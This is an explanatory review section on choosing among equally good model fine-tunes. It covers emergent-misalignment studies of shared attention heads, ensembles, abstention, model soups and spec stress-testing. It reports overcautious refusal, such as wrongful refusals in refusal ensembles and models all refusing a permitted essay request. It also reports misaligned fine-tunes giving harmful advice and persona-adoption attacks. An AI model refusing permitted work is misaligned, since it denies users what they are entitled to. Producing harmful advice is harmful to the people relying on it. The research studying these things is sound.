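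According to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found similar misalignment directions in independently trained fine-tunes in 2025 and used them to suppress misaligned behaviour across models. The directions therefore affected fine-tunes other than the ones they came from, though the behaviour was still general misalignment.

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) calculated a separate direction for each of several traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination. How far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's direction correlated strongly with how much the model then showed that trait. The directions came from the model before fine-tuning, so they could predict the behaviour of fine-tuned models they weren't fitted to. But each direction is meant to predict its own trait, so the result fits several dimensions of difference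 better than one.

In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu and colleagues compared a model's activations as it played many characters. The main component of the differences separates the default assistant from other roles. Limiting how far the activations could move away from the assistant end made the model more resistant to attacks that ask it to adopt a harmful persona. The researchers had not used these attacks to define the axis. The axis describes how a single model varies between roles, so fine-tunes of that model could still differ mainly in other ways.

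Haseeb and Tahir asked whether misaligned fine-tunes also share the components that produce these directions. They trained three low-rank adapters for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. To measure the change, they used pairs of prewritten answers to the same prompt, one harmful and one harmless. Write q_M(y) for the average log-probability per token that model M gives to answer y, and B for the base model. The preference-shift score is

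ΔS = [q_M(harmful) − q_M(harmless)] − [q_B(harmful) − q_B(harmless)].

A positive score means that fine-tuning made the harmful answer more likely relative to the harmless one. On ten prompts that Haseeb and Tahir had not used to calculate the directions, the medical, financial and sports fine-tunes had average scores of 0.290, 0.296 and 0.290, respectively.

The three fine-tunes score almost the same on this scale, but they differed when they wrote their own answers to 168 other prompts. The medical and sports fine-tunes gave harmful answers about 27% of the time, and the financial one 34.5%. Haseeb and Tahir caution that the score does not directly estimate how often a model generates harmful answers. The prewritten answers all came from the medical fine-tune, so they may suit that model better than the other two.

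To find the components responsible, Haseeb and Tahir tested attention heads, which carry information between positions in the text. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tune into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's activations in the misalignment direction. Of 368 heads, the same three ranked in the top five for all three fine-tunes. Two random sets of five would share at least one head only about 7% of the time. However, some heads in a given base model may have a large influence whatever the training data.

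They then had each fine-tune answer nine new prompts, 16 times each, with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by the base model's outputs. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Fine-tune | Unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

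The chosen heads clearly affected behaviour on prompts that weren't used to choose them, although more than half of the medical fine-tune's harmful answers remained. Haseeb and Tahir also transferred the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune to another. On average, the transferred outputs had 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference between the prewritten answers.

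Haseeb and Tahir conclude that the fine-tunes share attention heads that help cause misalignment and are partly interchangeable. They do not claim to have found all the components responsible or shown that the heads perform identical computations. They used one base model and one seed, and all three training sets consisted of bad advice. They measured only general misalignment, so the shared heads may be unrelated to differences in sycophancy or needless refusals.

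### Behaviours that move separately

Misaligned fine-tunes behave much worse on some questions than on others. A single dimension could still explain this, because models that differ in only one trait also fail difficult questions more often than easy ones. If so, roughly the same questions should be difficult for all the models.

Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tunes of the same model on different narrow datasets did not score nearly identically on individual questions. Some of the pattern comes from the pretrained model. On the two larger question sets, misaligned fine-tunes' harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.30 with those of the corresponding pretrained model, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variance between questions.

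Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) report a clearer separation in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on answers that are acceptable in one setting but would be harmful in another. In one dataset, the answers recommend selecting farm animals by sex, and the matching test covers equal treatment of men and women. In the second, the answers encourage researchers to keep and share data, and the test covers app users' privacy. In the third, the answers describe dangerous acts such as animals jumping from cliffs, and the test covers people's physical safety. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers.

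| Test | Before fine-tuning | After gender data | After privacy data | After safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 3.4% | 51.1% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| Privacy | 2.2% | 7.6% | 28.2% | 7.3% |
| Physical safety | 20.9% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 27.2% |
| General misalignment questions | 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Each dataset mainly increased misalignment on its own test, and the gender and privacy datasets reduced it on the physical safety test. All three fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers to fewer than 2% of the general questions, so a developer who used only those questions would consider the models about equally good.

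Adding general safety examples to the training data did not reliably reduce the privacy failures, even when there were four times as many safety examples as original ones. Adding good examples from the affected subject did reduce them. If one dimension controlled all these behaviours, the general safety examples should have reduced the privacy failures too.

Bakman and colleagues designed the datasets to cause particular failures and wrote test questions that resembled the training examples. Their results therefore show that behaviours can change separately, but not how often this happens in ordinary fine-tuning. Rewording the privacy questions weakened the effect without removing it. The researchers also found context confusion after training on Dolly, an ordinary instruction dataset.

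These results are compatible with the shared attention heads. Openly harmful advice seems to affect many behaviours at once, so fine-tunes trained on it may differ mainly in how far they have moved towards broad misalignment. A safety test would reject those that had moved furthest. The rest would then be more likely to differ in particular behaviours, such as deception or respect for privacy, which a general misalignment score measures poorly.

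## What should a developer do with several acceptable models?

When several fine-tunes pass the acceptance threshold, releasing the one with the highest score is often little better than picking at random, because small gaps between scores are mostly noise. It is usually better to choose by a property that the threshold doesn't cover, then check the choice on new data. A developer can also combine the models, have the system decline to answer where they disagree, or change the requirements so that fewer models pass.

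### Choosing by a further criterion

When several models are equally accurate, a developer can pick the fairest or most robust without losing accuracy, as Black, Raghavan and Barocas point out in *Model Multiplicity* (2022). They warn that a developer who looks only at accuracy leaves every other property to chance and may get a model that is arbitrarily bad on fairness. In the United States, a lender may also be liable if an equally accurate model would have produced smaller disparities between groups. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, by Black, Koepke and colleagues, argues that companies in housing, employment and credit should have a duty to search for such models.

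Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, recommend that developers compute the whole Rashomon set before choosing a model. Developers can then loop through the stored set to find the best model under any new constraint, without further training. In their loan-data example, seven kinds of model predicted defaults with 70% to 74% accuracy but relied on different variables. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised one model's loss by 18% and another's by 1%.

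This optimism applies mainly to noisy data in tables and to simple models such as small decision trees. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) puts the same limit on a related claim, that very simple models do about as well as complicated ones. Even in these cases, finding the whole set takes much more computation than finding one good model. A language-model developer can only choose among the fine-tunes it has trained.

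A search through that smaller collection can still help. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT fine-tunes averaged 28% accuracy on sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, while the best of them reached 55%. Picking that one would have lowered accuracy on the ordinary test by at most 1.2 points. But 55% is barely better than guessing, and no fine-tune scored above 4% on passive sentences, so a developer who needed a model that handles those would not have found one by searching.

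Loosening the threshold gives a developer more models to choose from, but they may be less accurate on average. Dai and colleagues prove that with enough data and a small tolerance, the average member of the largest possible Rashomon set is worse than the best model by the full tolerance. Under those conditions, a developer who allows a two-point drop in accuracy should expect most candidates to be about two points worse than the best. Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way may not cluster near the limit, because training reduces the loss.

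### The best of several runs

Choosing the best of k runs makes its score look better than it is. Each measured score is a true score plus an error, and the highest one tends to come from a model with a lucky error. Suppose that the true scores have a standard deviation of τ across runs, the errors have a standard deviation of s, and both follow normal distributions. The winner's score then exceeds its true score by an average of

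cₖ · s² / √(τ² + s²),

where cₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20.

Suppose a developer tests ten fine-tuned models on 2,000 items, and any two models differ in correctness on about 200 of them. The sampling error that the models don't share then has a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points per model. If all ten models are equally good, the top scorer's result will be about 0.8 points too high on average. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the top scorer will average about 1.1 points above the group mean, and only half of that lead will be real.

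The effect is proportionally larger for rare harms. If 20 identical fine-tunes each respond harmfully to 0.5% of prompts, each would average 10 harmful responses on 2,000 prompts, but the lowest of the 20 counts would average between 4 and 5. A developer who reported the lowest count would, on average, understate the true rate by more than half.

The developer can correct this bias by testing the chosen model on items that played no part in the choice and reporting that score. If the model fails and the developer tries the runner-up on the same items, the bias starts to return, so it helps to set the number of attempts in advance. The same applies to the scores that decide which models pass the acceptance threshold.

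Retesting a model on new data from the same source corrects only for luck in the earlier result. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that a model chosen for being less discriminatory on the available data can be more discriminatory in use.

### What a search can miss

Jain and colleagues also tested the optimistic view in a setting with more qualified candidates than places. They used data modelled on a real hospital's patients to simulate a care programme with places for only some of every 1,000 patients. A patient qualified if they would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses in the following year.

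The researchers used four methods to collect models with nearly the same validation loss, then filled the places with the patients each model ranked highest. They compared these selections with every possible selection that had the same number of qualified patients. The table covers the case with 250 places and 32% of patients qualified. The illness ratio is the number of active illnesses among selected black patients divided by the number among selected white patients. A ratio above 1 suggests that black patients had to be sicker to get a place.

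| Source of the selections | Models | Different selections | Chance that two selections treat a patient the same way | Lowest illness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different input variables | 1,674 | 502 | 95% | 1.12 |
| Resampled training data | 997 | 997 | 97% | 1.12 |
| Shuffled data order | 959 | 75 | 99% | 1.19 |
| Perturbed weights | 999 | 54 | 99% | 1.18 |
| All equally useful selections | – | – | 80% | 0.86 |

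Depending on the method, between 15% and 30% of qualified patients never got a place from any model, so using a different acceptable model in each hospital would not have helped them. Jain and colleagues attribute this to the sampling methods, the rule of always taking the top-ranked patients, and data that cause some qualified people to score poorly under every model. They suggest that a weighted lottery might produce more of the equally useful selections of patients than searching for more models would.

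The comparison sets a somewhat unfair standard because it depends on hindsight. Nobody knows when selecting patients which ones will be qualified, so no method could choose freely among all the equally useful selections. Some of the gap therefore reflects how hard illness is to predict.

A chatbot doesn't hand out scarce places, so the 15% to 30% figure doesn't carry over to it. The number of different selections may be more relevant. Resampling the training data gave a different selection for every model, while shuffling its order gave only 75 different selections across 959 models. The shuffled models were snapshots from successive passes through the data, which partly explains why they were so alike. A developer who wants a real choice between fine-tunes should probably vary the data as well as the seed.

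### Averaging weights or outputs

Instead of choosing one fine-tune, a developer can average the weights of several:

w̄ = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / k.

A developer can average the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, which researchers call a model soup. The soup takes no more compute to run than a single model. A common method starts with the best model and adds each of the others only if the new average does at least as well on validation data. Because the validation data is used to choose the models, the finished soup needs a final test on fresh data.

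Averaging the weights works when the fine-tunes lie in one low-loss region, as the RoBERTa fine-tunes did, but can fail when a loss barrier separates them, as it did the two BERT clusters. With low-rank adapters, averaging the B and A matrices separately can also erase a correction that the adapters share. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both 1 in one adapter and both −1 in the other. Each adapter makes the same correction, BA = 1, but the averages of B and A are both zero, so the correction disappears. Averaging the products BA preserves it.

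A soup is a new model, and it may be unsafe even if all its ingredients scored well. On the path that Juneja and colleagues found between BERT clusters, behaviour on new inputs got much worse while the ordinary loss hardly changed. The developer therefore has to run every safety test on the soup itself.

An ensemble keeps the models separate and combines their outputs, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. If three models each get 10% of items wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote gets 2.8% wrong. If they all fail on the same items, it still gets 10% wrong. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' fine-tunes were wrong on 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test pairs, so no majority vote among them could score above 94.6%. On the passive sentences, where the models averaged 1% accuracy, a majority vote could be right on at most about 2%.

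For free text, an ensemble of k models can average their probabilities for each next token, which takes k times the computation of one model. A simpler rule is to refuse a request if any member refuses it. With three models that each comply with 2% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 5% of harmless ones, independent errors would cut harmful compliance to 0.0008% but raise wrongful refusals to 14%. If the models made identical errors, neither rate would change. Chang and colleagues' fine-tunes from one pretraining run had nearly the same refusal rates on each prompt, so three of them might offer little more protection than sampling one three times. Members from different pretraining runs would probably share fewer errors, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did.

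An ensemble also doesn't fully remove the arbitrariness of choosing one model, because many different ensembles may fit the data equally well (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, 2018).

### Declining to answer where models disagree

A person who is refused a loan may reasonably ask why the lender didn't use an equally accurate model that would have approved it. Black, Raghavan and Barocas see this question as a serious problem for justifying automated decisions. One response is to run several acceptable models on each case, decide automatically only if enough of them agree, and send the other cases to a person. Jain and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Cooper and colleagues, in which an ensemble abstains when its members' predictions are too inconsistent.

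Based on McCoy and colleagues' results, a system that answered only when all 100 fine-tunes agreed would refer at least 28% of the ordinary test pairs to a person. It would be wrong on at most 7.5% of the rest, compared with about 16% for a single fine-tune answering everything. All 100 models would share the system's remaining errors.

Referrals can also affect some groups more than others. In Marx and colleagues' data on violent rearrest, ambiguity was about twice as high for African-American defendants as for white defendants. Sending all the ambiguous cases to a judge would give African-American defendants more human attention but also more delay, and the judge may be biased too.

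A chatbot can't wait for a person to review each unclear request. It could ask the user for more information or answer more cautiously, but it would still need several models running and a grader to decide whether their replies differ in any important way. A score from a single model, like Hamman and colleagues' measure of local stability, would take less compute, although they tested it only on classification.

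### Narrowing the set

A developer can also change the tests, training data or model design so that fewer kinds of model are acceptable. Adding a test rules out the models that fail it. Adding data can make an unwanted solution fit the training set less well, as moving the coin did in Langosco and colleagues' game. The new data must target the specific fault, as Bakman and colleagues found with privacy failures.

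A more ambitious approach fixes part of a model's internal structure before training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published by the company Guide Labs in August 2026, does this with an 8-billion-weight model called Steerling-8B. Guide Labs first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and writing styles, and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. The model has to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts, so that the score ℓ for a possible next token y is a sum,

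ℓ_y = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave out. The layer also contains concepts that the model learns for itself, without labels from the library. By Guide Labs' measure, concepts account for about 89% of the model's output after instruction tuning.

Every training run would use the same library and the same method of calculating contributions, so a developer could compare two runs concept by concept. The runs would still have different weights, and the design doesn't force them to give each concept the same influence. When it detects a concept such as "poisons", one run might lower the score of a dangerous answer a lot, while another might lower it only slightly. Training several copies and comparing their contributions on the same prompts would show how much the design narrows the set of acceptable models.

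It is hard to judge how much the constraints reduce capability. The instruction-tuned Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for LLaMA3 8B and 27.9% for the older LLaMA2 7B. Guide Labs says that comparable models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, which could explain much of the gap. It also says that the guarantees are weaker if a developer adds the constraints only during fine-tuning, which is all that most developers could do.

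### Using disagreement to find gaps in the rules

Acceptable models may disagree because the developer never decided what they should do. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used this idea to look for gaps in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company's models should behave.

They started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models express in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests that put the two values in conflict, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. After filtering, they had more than 410,000 scenarios. In one, the user asks whether an internet company should charge poorer regions less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness.

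Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the scenarios. Claude 4 Opus scored every response on each of the scenario's two values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a scenario is the standard deviation of the models' scores on one value or the other, whichever is larger. If five models score 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 on one value, the standard deviation is about 1.8, above the researchers' cut-off of 1.5 for high disagreement.

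The researchers then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models rated each response, and the researchers counted it as failing if at least two rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios.

| Scenarios | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
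| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

All five OpenAI models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. If the models try different approaches and all break the rules, the rules may be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a model that answers a risky research question may break a safety rule, while one that refuses may break the rule to assume good intentions.

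The rates depend heavily on the judges, who agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). If a single judge's objection fails a response, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios are artificial, that they relied mainly on Claude models to measure disagreement, and that the differences could have causes other than gaps in the specification. The twelve models differ in size, training data and much else, so they aren't equally good in the sense used here. A developer could remove many of these other causes by running the same test on several fine-tunes of one base model, all trained on the same rules.

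A search for disagreement between models would still miss problems that all of them share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which the researchers consider a breach of the specification's rule on presenting any point of view.

### Reporting the range over runs

A developer who claims that a training method is safe, or safer than another, is making a claim about future runs as well as the released model. One score can't support that claim. A better report would give the number of runs and the average, standard deviation and worst score across all of them, including any that failed the threshold.

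The range alone is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs and 3.7 with 20. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, but estimates from only a few runs are imprecise. With five runs, the 95% interval for the true value extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Five runs without a failure also provide little evidence about rare failures, as the earlier calculation showed.

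The extra compute needed depends on which stage the developer repeats. Suppose fine-tuning uses 2% as much compute as pretraining. Nineteen extra fine-tuning runs would then use 38% as much compute as the original pretraining, while nineteen extra pretraining runs would use 19 times as much. The developer could save compute by repeating only the last part of fine-tuning, but this leaves out variation from earlier stages. Repeating the whole process with a smaller model would also save compute, but the results may mislead because the effect of the seed changes with model size.

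Testing every run adds work, because each needs its own sampled and graded replies. A developer who can't test all the runs at length could give each one a short test and save the longest for the model it intends to release. Users will encounter only that model, so a good average over the other runs won't protect them from its particular faults.
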